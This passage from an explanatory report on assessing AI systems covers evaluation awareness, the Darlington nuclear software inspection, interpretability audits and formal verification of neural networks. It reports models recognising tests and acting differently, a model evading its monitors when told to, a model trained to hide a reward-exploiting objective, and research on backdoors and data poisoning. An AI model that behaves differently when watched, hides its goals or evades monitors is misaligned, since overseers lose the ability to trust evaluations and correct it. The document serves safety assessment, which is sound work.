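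### Models that can tell a test from real use

Random testing assumes that the system would treat the same request in the same way in a test and in use. A language model may not, if it can recognise the test. Suppose a model recognises a share w of tests, never fails in those, and otherwise fails at its true rate θ. The measured failure rate is then

(1 − w) · θ.

If w is 99 percent, a true failure rate of one in 1,000 looks like one in 100,000 in testing. Then 3,000 clean tests count as only 30, so they support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If w is 100 percent, the tests give no information about the failure rate in use.

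This is a worst case, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, or behave worse if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. But *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) cites several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. An assessor therefore can't assume that recognition is harmless.

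Models have for some time shown signs of recognising when they are being tested. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some tests. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These rates are only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

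Li and colleagues asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

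The score may partly depend on which model wrote the transcripts. All the judges rated real transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as more lifelike than those by other models, and which model wrote them explained about 11 percent of the variation in ratings of real transcripts. Li and colleagues regard their result as an upper limit on what the models would detect without being asked.

OpenAI found a far wider gap between its own tests and real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce the transcripts, then had separate copies of GPT-5.2 examine them:

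| What the examining model found | Real conversations | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript comes from a test | 5.38 percent | 98.9–100 percent |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is in an alignment test | 0.018 percent | 1.2–26.8 percent |
| The model's reasoning discusses how others oversee or grade it | 0.12 percent | 61.9–76.0 percent |

The examining model usually relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py", many of which a developer could remove. Simulated deployment avoids most of them by starting from real conversations, and its rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Recognition does not have to fall to zero, because the measured failure rate is still right if a model classifies 5 percent of both real and simulated conversations as likely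 tests and changes its behavior in the same way in both.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses for OpenAI's coding agent. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. When the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the matching code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

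Models' recognition of tests has already weakened the evidence for particular releases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model too often mentioned being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs that it was considering whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

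OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as they did for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research also found low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra but, according to the newsletter Transformer, concluded that these were not substantial evidence either way because the model recognised the tests so often. The simulation is probably the better guide to ordinary coding work, but its monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade them when told to.

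Realistic tests are hardest to build for the most dangerous situations. The UK's AI Security Institute compares its alignment tests with records of its own staff using an AI coding agent, to separate clues in the environment that a model is being tested from clues in the task itself. Better engineering can remove the clues in the environment. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that probably nobody has given a model yet, so a model that knows how people normally use it could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. Logs of real conversations can't solve this problem because they contain no such tasks.

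## Inspecting programs and learned models

Some dangerous situations are too rare to come up in testing, and a language model may recognise a test that imitates one. An assessor can instead try to examine the system itself. Canadian engineers did this in 1989 and 1990 with the software that shuts down the reactors at the Darlington nuclear station, after years of testing had failed to satisfy the regulator.

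### The shutdown software at Darlington

Each of Darlington's four reactors has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. According to Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, these shutdown systems were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to run on software.

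Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed most of the people involved for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993). In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told the utility, Ontario Hydro, that it had no objection in principle to software. By the end of 1986 its staff found the documents hard to review, and in 1987 they hired Parnas. He concluded that nobody could tell from the documents whether the software was adequate, and recommended rewriting it. Ontario Hydro and AECL, the state-owned company that developed the systems, refused, arguing that the code had a good history and that a rewrite might introduce new faults. In January 1989 Parnas proposed inspecting the existing code mathematically instead.

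Asmis explains in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* why the regulator wanted more than tests. Engineers test a reactor's containment building at 1.15 times its design pressure, and if it holds, they can expect it to hold at every lower pressure. Software tests give no such assurance about untested inputs. The usual engineering remedies also work less well for software, because a second copy of a program repeats the first one's errors, and programmers who work separately tend to make related mistakes.

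### How the inspection worked

Wassyng and colleagues describe four steps, which the engineers followed for each shutdown system:

1. AECL and Ontario Hydro wrote a mathematically precise reference document, mostly in tables, that set out how the system should behave.
2. A team of analysts wrote a table for each subprogram in the code. It gave the outputs directly in terms of the inputs and left out all the intermediate variables.
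3. A second team, independent of the first, compared the two sets of tables and worked out whether each mathematical difference changed the system's behaviour.
4. The companies presented the results to the regulator in a walkthrough, with an independent consultant as moderator.

Suppose a sensor should signal a shutdown at a reading of 100 or more, stop signalling at 95 or less, and keep its previous state in between so that it does not flicker on and off. If the programmer has written "greater than 100" by mistake, such a comparison can find the error.

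| Output | Reading in the reference document | Reading in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 100 or more | More than 100 |
| Same as before | More than 95 but less than 100 | More than 95, up to 100 |
| Do not shut down | 95 or less | 95 or less |

Comparing the tables side by side shows that they differ at a reading of exactly 100. If the sensor can give 4,096 equally likely readings, 1,000 random tests have a 78 percent chance of missing that value.

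The format also helps inspectors notice missing cases. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, give two conditions that a proper table must meet. If its rows apply under the conditions c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, then

c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is always true, and cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is always false for any two different rows.

The first condition means that every input falls under some row, and the second means that no input falls under two. If the last row of the reference document had contained "less than 95", a reading of exactly 95 would have had no required output, and checking the first condition would have exposed the gap.

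The work was slow, even though nearly all of the first system's code listing was comments and only about 2,500 lines were executable. Kelly, a retired employee of the utility who worked on the inspection, recalls in *Parnas Tables* that one routine with 34 executable lines needed about 21 pages of tables. The specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders for each system. At one point 25 to 30 people were working on the verification, with almost no software to help them beyond a spreadsheet program. Kelly worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year, although Parnas had written that inspectors need quiet time to think, with breaks, evenings and weekends off.

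### What the inspectors found

Parnas reports that the inspection found 218 discrepancies after six years of careful testing. A discrepancy is a difference between the documents and the code, and many are harmless. According to Craigen and colleagues, the engineers changed the code only where a discrepancy raised a safety concern, which happened in "a few instances". Parnas told Craigen and colleagues of one major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed.

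The others they interviewed were less alarmed. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that nobody had found any safety-related problem. Richard Taylor, who reviewed the work for the regulator, said nobody had found a safety-critical one, though he may have meant in the final version. Craigen and colleagues concluded that an earlier version had safety-related discrepancies and that the final one had none that anybody knew of. So only a handful of the 218 seem to have mattered to safety.

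Even a handful of faults supports Parnas's claim that inspection can find serious faults that testing misses. But the testing at Darlington was weaker than its six-year length might suggest. When Parnas visited the station and asked to see the results of one test, they contained a discrepancy that nobody had noticed. Staff were checking the results by hand and were several months behind. Some of the faults may therefore have shown up in tests without anyone seeing them, which would be a failure of the oracle (the check on test results) rather than of testing itself. An ambiguous document can also mislead the tester in the same way as the programmer.

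The inspection had gaps too. Inspectors compared the program text with the requirements but did not examine the tools that turn the text into machine instructions. Asmis writes that the regulator judged these tools reliable from their record in service and checked them only through testing. Kelly complains that the process left out the compiler, the timing and the small operating system at the core of the second shutdown system, although Craigen and colleagues report a separate analysis of processes that run at unpredictable times. Kelly also thought the inspectors focused too much on whether the code met its requirements and too little on whether the system met its objectives, a difference that later proved important in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

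### Cost, licence and redesign

Accounts of the cost differ widely. Craigen and colleagues say the inspection took 35 person-years and a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers, or about C$4 million. Kelly calculates $18 million, apparently for 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. Kelly also says the project spent more than $30 million in all "with no increase in safety".

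The delay probably cost more than the work. Ontario Hydro was paying C$20 million a month in interest, and Craigen and colleagues estimate that the shutdown software held up the licence for at least two or three months and perhaps a year. That comes to between C$40 million and C$240 million, compared with the C$1 million the utility had originally expected software to save. Parnas noted, however, that vibration and faulty bearings were also delaying the station.

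Kelly's verdict is hard to reconcile with the changes engineers made for safety reasons. Kelly also overlooks part of the purpose of inspection. Even if the inspectors had found nothing, the regulator would have had much better grounds for trusting the software, and it was unwilling to license the station without them.

The regulator allowed the first reactor to run at low power in November 1989, after the inspection of the first shutdown system, and at full power in February 1990. It wrote that the software was acceptable for the present but unsuitable in the longer term, and asked for a redesign. Until the redesign, Ontario Hydro could not change the software, because the regulator believed that any change might require repeating the whole inspection.

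In the 1990s redesign, the engineers wrote the tables before the code. They checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, so they had two smaller comparisons to make instead of one very large one. They also listed likely future changes and confined each to a single module. Wassyng and Lawford (2005), in *Software tools for safety-critical software development*, report that the people checking the code still wrote tables from it by hand and compared them with the design's tables.

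The new software for the first shutdown system had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and 60 modules. A theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs) verified about 70 percent of the more than 200 design blocks, and engineers justified the rest by hand. They also repeated the prover's work by hand, because regulators give little credit to a tool that could let an error through unnoticed. The tools were still useful because they could recheck all the machine proofs overnight after any change.

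The regulator did not repeat all this work. After the developers had finished, it picked a slice of the software and went through it with them. Wassyng and colleagues recommend this approach to other certifiers, since developers cannot prepare for the check if they don't know in advance which part will be chosen. Suppose the regulator checks 20 of 200 blocks at random. If ten are faulty, it has a 66 percent chance of picking at least one of them, but if only one is faulty, the chance is 10 percent. Checking a slice is therefore a reasonable way to judge how carefully the developers worked, but the developers still have to inspect every block themselves.

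According to Parnas, the plant's software had been in active use and changing for 15 years by 2005, with only one error found. That is a good record for code that kept changing, but it is weak statistical evidence of reliability because shutdown systems seldom have to act. If each of the four reactors needed a shutdown twice a year, there were at most 120 demands in 15 years, and 120 demands without a failure would support only a limit of one failure in 40 demands. The systems were required to be unavailable less than one-thousandth of the time. Most of the confidence in them must therefore come from the inspection and the tests.

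### Why the method does not transfer to a neural network

In *The Role of Inspection in Software Quality Assurance*, Parnas and Lawford describe inspection as a policy of divide and conquer. They write that inspectors should examine small parts in isolation without overlooking anything, and that if all the parts are correct, the whole must be correct too. Nobody should need detailed knowledge of one part to inspect another. They add that no inspection is perfect, because inspectors take shortcuts and misunderstand things.

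Darlington's inspectors had a precise specification, which a chatbot mostly lacks. An assessor can still write precise rules about a few things, such as never showing one customer another's account number. Some other networks are easier to specify, such as one that plays chess, which must make legal moves that a short program can define.

A network's layers and units also have no stated purpose to check them against. A unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a behaviour usually depends on many units. An inspector who understood one layer perfectly would still not know whether the next layer used its output safely.

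Covering every case is harder still. Many simple networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged (on) and turn a negative one into zero (off). For any given pattern of units that are on or off, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In principle, an inspector could write the whole network as a table with one row for each pattern, covering every possible input, like the tables at Darlington. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these can never occur, but in a network with many inputs there are still far too many left to list.

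Parnas argues in *Inspection of safety-critical software using program-function tables* (1994) that only a systematic procedure based on a sound mathematical model can give confidence that inspectors have considered all cases and sequences of events. Researchers have several ways of looking inside a learned model, but none yet provides such a procedure for large models.

### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

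Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable idea, then traced which features influenced the answer to a particular prompt.

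When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its internal features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered Sacramento. They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. It combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one. An assessor who relied on the model's own account would have been wrong about how it did the addition.

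This kind of research can find flaws, including some that a model's replies would not reveal, but it can't show that none remain. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. Each trace also explains only one prompt. Darlington's inspectors could finish because they had a list of subprograms and each table covered every input. An inspector who has explained a language model's behavior on a thousand prompts has no comparable way to tell what is left to check.

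### Audits with planted flaws

Another way to judge an inspection method is to plant a flaw and see whether inspectors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training, even where the ratings were mistaken. They invented 52 supposed reward-model errors, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them. The model learned to exploit these errors, including some it had only read about, and did not reveal the objective when asked.

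Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three found the objective, using a mixture of internal features, attempts to provoke the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team failed; it was the only one that had no access to the model's weights or training data and could only send it messages.

This is good evidence that auditors can find a hidden flaw, and some evidence that access matters. However, the training documents described the invented errors openly, so auditors could find them directly by searching. A flaw that arose by accident might not be described in the training data.

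An assessor also needs to know what a clean audit is worth. If p is the probability that a model has a serious flaw and r is the chance that the audit would find it, the probability of a flaw after a clean audit is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].

Suppose the probability p that a model has a flaw is 10 percent before an audit. Three of the four teams found the flaw, which might suggest that the probability r of an audit finding a flaw that is present is 75 percent. A clean audit would then lower the probability of a flaw to 2.7 percent. But three successes in four are compatible with any r from about 19 to 99 percent, so the probability of a flaw after a clean audit could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 8 percent. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because all four teams examined the same model with the same flaw. To estimate r properly, researchers would have to plant many different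 flaws in many models, and flaws that people think of planting may be easier to find than those that training produces.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a flaw that no feasible amount of testing will detect and, for some types of model, one that no feasible examination of the weights will detect either.

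That theorem covers sabotage by a capable developer and does not address how hard accidental flaws are to detect. It matters most to buyers who don't trust their model's supplier, because they can't rule out sabotage by inspecting the model and have to rely on controls over who trained it and how.

### Proofs and estimates from a model's internals

Researchers who understand how a network works can sometimes use that understanding to prove something about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small language-model-style networks to pick the largest number in a short list, and developed 102 strategies for proving a lower limit on their accuracy.

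The simplest proof of the network's accuracy runs it on every possible input. This gives an exact figure, but takes about 17 million runs for lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. A shorter proof relies on how the network works. If the network gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the number with the most weight, researchers can bound how far each step departs from the ideal without trying every list.

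Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. A proof has to assume that anything the explanation leaves out always does the most harm possible, and these allowances add up from one step to the next. Better explanations led to stronger guarantees, so the length and strength of a proof give an objective measure of how well someone understands a network. This measure is useful to a certifier because a plausible explanation in words may be wrong. But a proof that a network is at least 95 percent accurate leaves room for a flaw in the other 5 percent, which only a guarantee of 100 percent would exclude. The networks in these proofs were also very simple and only compared a few numbers.

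Estimates require less than proofs. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method, which searches through a small model's activations, can estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred in testing. An assessor could use it to show that a known kind of failure is more likely than previously thought. It can't show that no serious flaw remains, because someone must first specify which event to look for.

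### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automated verification, argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (September 2026) that people can check a neural network's properties only by testing it, because nobody can explain the network. Tests can reveal defects but can't prove that there are none, so claims about an AI system's behaviour "can only be refuted", whereas verification can prove claims about a conventional system.

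Sifakis adds that testers of conventional software can at least measure their coverage, for example by checking that they have run every line and branch, but that AI systems have no equivalent measure. Testing the hardest cases does not solve the problem, because in experiments with simulated driving systems, a car could handle a complicated intersection and then fail in a simpler version of the same situation.

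Sifakis's statement is too broad if it covers every neural network. A network with fixed weights is a precisely defined mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it, as Gross and colleagues did. The obstacles are the network's size and the lack of a specification, and both vary from system to system. The statement fits today's large language models much better, since nobody has come close to proving that one of them has no dangerous flaw.

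Sifakis holds that random testing cannot provide sufficient evidence about self-driving cars, however many miles they cover in simulation. That is right if the claim is that a car has no dangerous fault. But representative tests or miles on real roads can support the claim that serious crashes are rarer than some limit, as Waymo's do. The argument is therefore strong against using tests to show trustworthiness, but much weaker against using them to estimate reliability.

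The contrast with conventional systems is also less sharp than Sifakis suggests. At Darlington the proofs covered the program text, but the regulator accepted the compiler on the basis of tests and past use. Still, Darlington's inspectors had to take only the compiler and a few other components on trust, while an assessor of a language model has to take the central component on trust.

### What ordinary inspection can still cover

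A company that uses a language model also uses many things that people can inspect in the ordinary way, including training data if there is not too much of it. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read 10 trillion words, but a few people can read the several thousand examples that a company might use to adapt a model to its own work.

For larger collections, inspectors have to sample or search. Sampling finds common problems well but is poor at finding rare ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger that made a model write gibberish, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. If 250 malicious documents were scattered among a billion, a random sample of a million would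 have a 78 percent chance of containing none. A search for the trigger phrase would find them at once, but only if the inspector knew the phrase.

The code surrounding the model is much easier to inspect. It includes conventional programs that retrieve documents, pass the model's requests to other systems, filter its replies and record what it does. Faults in these programs can be as serious as faults in the model. An inspector with a list of required components could have found the component missing from Nubank's server without simulating any conversations.

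Limits on what the model can do most closely resemble the approach at Darlington. The station has a large, complicated control system that adjusts the reactor's power, and separate shutdown systems that only stop the reactor. Asmis writes that the control system never underwent the mathematical inspection because the method was too laborious for it. The regulator could accept this because the small shutdown systems had undergone the inspection. Wassyng and colleagues consider the separation essential, and say that combining control and safety would make a system far too complex for anyone to guarantee.

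A company can treat a model in the same way as the control system. Suppose an AI agent pays suppliers, and a small program checks every payment against a limit of $1,000 per payment and $5,000 per day:

| Payment is within both limits | A person has approved it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Pay |
| No | Yes | Pay |
| No | No | Block |

Every case falls under exactly one row of this table. An inspector can compare the table with the code line by line without knowing anything about the model. If they match, the inspector would have good reason to be confident that the agent cannot spend more than $5,000 a day without a person's approval, however badly the model behaves.

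That confidence depends on which limits the company chose and on every payment going through the program, and the table shows neither. If the company had set only the limit per payment, the table would still be complete, but the agent could make 500 payments of $999 in a day. If the agent has a password that lets it pay suppliers directly, or permission to edit the program, it can bypass the check, so an inspector has to examine the agent's accounts and permissions as carefully as the code.

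## What formal verification proves about AI systems

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a specification for every input in a stated set. A neural network's units have too many on-off patterns to check one by one, but a computer can sometimes give the same assurance by proving a statement about a whole range of inputs at once. The proof rules out even a fault that only one input in a trillion within the set would trigger, but it gives no assurance about inputs outside the set.

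### A proof over every input

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Each "max" is an on-off unit, which gives zero when it is off. Suppose the specification requires that y never exceeds 1.

The method that takes the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range. This proves that y lies between 0 and 2 but doesn't show whether y can exceed 1. The bound is too high because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

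Branching, which means splitting the problem into cases, removes the contradiction. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit gives zero and y = x₁ − x₂. If x₂ is larger, the first unit gives zero and y = x₂ − x₁. Both differences are at most 1, and every input falls under one of these cases, so the specification always holds. If the specification had required y to stay below 0.9, the same split would have led to a counterexample, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

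Better bounds can sometimes avoid the split. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both units with this line gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

This is linear bound propagation, the basis of the best current tools. It can't always prove a true property on its own. For example, y also never exceeds x₁ + x₂, but when both inputs are 0 the lines still allow y to be 1, so proving this requires splitting the problem. Most tools therefore calculate bounds, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and calculate new bounds for each part.

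Verification takes more computation as networks grow, for two reasons. First, loose bounds get looser from layer to layer. In a network with ten layers of such units, each taking differences between outputs of the layer before, the true output would still never exceed 1, but the interval bound would be 1,024. Second, each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 40 of them can produce about a trillion. Often a split decides other units too, as in the example, where two units led to two cases instead of four. But in *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

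### Aircraft collision avoidance

The verification tool Reluplex was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's engineers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and worried that this was too much memory for certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 units and receives five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

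Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those were random and free of failures, they would support a limit of about one failure in 500,000 encounters, but they could not exclude bad advice somewhere between the tested points. These are some of the properties that Katz and colleagues tried to prove:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
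| "Clear of conflict" keeps a good score when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Never "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead (first version) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| "Strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| No strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – |
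| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

For the property in the top row, the tool made about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns of 300 units. Verification can therefore take far less computation in practice than in the worst case. The counterexample in the bottom row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that engineers had also seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network.

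Tools have become much faster since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools solved all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

### The state of the art in 2026

The same competition ran again in July 2026. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers set 3,618 problems on 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a requirement on the outputs and a time limit. Tools gain 10 points for a right answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

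α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors, won in both years. Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The 2025 results for α,β-CROWN give a good idea of what is feasible within time limits of seconds to minutes:

| Problems | Parameters | Inputs to the network | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
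|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

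A network's number of parameters poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. The tool settled all 18 problems for VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It failed to settle 75 of the 200 problems for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. These transformers belong to the same family of networks as large language models, and their designers kept them shallow and narrow to make them easier to verify.

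None of the networks in the competition is a text-generating language model. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small one, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers. A proof about it would also have to cover long sequences of words, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Nothing in the competition suggests that faster versions of the current tools will soon be able to verify such a model.

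### Whole regions and chosen examples

The proofs in the table differ greatly in how much of a system's use they cover. The ACAS Xu property about an intruder directly ahead covers a region of situations that pilots and engineers can describe. If the proof is right, no combination of distances, angles and speeds in that region produces "clear of conflict".

Most proofs about networks that process images cover only small changes to chosen examples. For instance, a verifier may prove that changing each pixel of a correctly labelled photograph by up to 1/255 of the brightness range will not change the label. This property, called local robustness, means an attacker cannot change the label with alterations that small, but it gives no assurance about the next photograph, even one of the same object taken a second later. The changes can also be tiny in physical terms, such as the camera movements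 of around a hundredth of a millimetre covered by one set of problems in the competition.

Larger regions take longer to verify. Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove that changing any of the values in one ACAS Xu input by up to 0.01 would not alter the network's advice, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network on slightly different inputs, but this worked only on small networks.

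An assessor can extend local proofs to a whole operational profile only by using statistics. If 100 photographs drawn at random from expected use all have a robustness proof, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the property holds for at least 97 percent of such photographs. Each proof establishes robustness around one photograph, but 100 proofs leave as much uncertainty about the other photographs as 100 ordinary tests would. The competition's success rates can't serve as such an estimate because several of its image sets exclude cases that a simple method could already prove.

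Counterexamples are more conclusive, because a single confirmed one refutes a claim of robustness. In the traffic-sign problems, α,β-CROWN found a small input change that caused a misclassification in 43 of 45 cases and proved robustness in none.

### No formula for "pedestrian" or "harmful"

A verifier needs the specification as a formula. "Keep at least two metres from any object" can be written as one, given the positions of the objects. Nobody has a formula that identifies every arrangement of pixels showing a pedestrian, and with one there would be little need to train a network to find pedestrians. "Harmful" is even harder to formalise, since whether an answer about mixing chemicals is harmful can depend on who asks and why. According to *Trustworthy AI*, verification of AI systems will be limited to what people can formalise.

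The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to such a specification. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. For each problem, researchers collected reworded versions of a sentence, some of them written by a language model. Another language model turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

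α,β-CROWN settled every one of these problems, but a proof about a box is not a proof about a meaning. A wording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and many points inside it correspond to no sentence at all. The language model that turns sentences into numbers is also outside the proof, although it is by far the larger part of the system.

Even a precise specification can be wrong. For situations similar to those in the top row of the ACAS Xu table, Katz and colleagues tried to prove that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring option. This property was false for 35 networks. The engineers later accepted the behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The formula was wrong, so proving that the networks satisfied it would not have made them safer.

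### When the model of the world is wrong

A property of a whole car or aircraft depends on its surroundings, so the proof needs a mathematical model of them. One set of test problems involves a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. No one can describe every image the camera might produce, so the researchers attached a second network that generates images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Verifiers can handle four inputs easily, and several tools settled all 60 problems, proving 59 of them.

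Those proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. If it never learned to produce a taxiway under snow, the proofs don't apply to snow, and the certifier can't tell this from the proofs. For another set of problems, about the stability of a small drone, the researchers replaced the equations of flight with a network trained to approximate them.

*Trustworthy AI* describes a circularity in any attempt to fill this gap. To state which unseen inputs a proof should cover, the assessor has to make assumptions about those inputs, and these may be the same assumptions the developers made when they built the model. The article suggests checking the assumptions in another way, such as with statistical tests.

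Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993, long before anyone verified neural networks of useful size, that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product itself in the real world. Engineers of physical structures can allow for such a mismatch by adding strength, but software has no clear equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini expected this problem to remain however good the methods became. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but did not think this was possible for any problem in 1993.

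They also suggest a cautious way to put a number on the gap, which is to assume that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. Suppose a proof rules out a certain failure as long as the sensors report distances correctly. Then

PFD ≤ the probability that the sensors are wrong on a demand.

If the sensors are wrong once in 10,000 demands, the proof supports an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the rate of that failure, and a more rigorous proof would not lower it. The assessor can estimate the sensors' error rate only from tests or experience.

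### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order of operations can differ between processors, so a network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

Kaulen and colleagues found cases in 2025 where a counterexample violated the specification on one computer but not on another. The organisers tightened their rules for 2026 and now replay every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If a counterexample violates the specification only when they allow a small rounding margin, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise another tool that claimed a proof, so two tools can give opposite answers without either losing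 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes the results repeatable but can't settle such borderline cases for every machine. Some tools allow for rounding in the proof itself, which makes them slower. A certifier should ask for such a proof, or at least for one with a margin much larger than any likely rounding error.

The verifier is itself a program and can have faults. Littlewood and Strigini also objected that proofs can be mistaken, whether people or software produce them, and that discovering a mistake would not show how often the product fails. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly.

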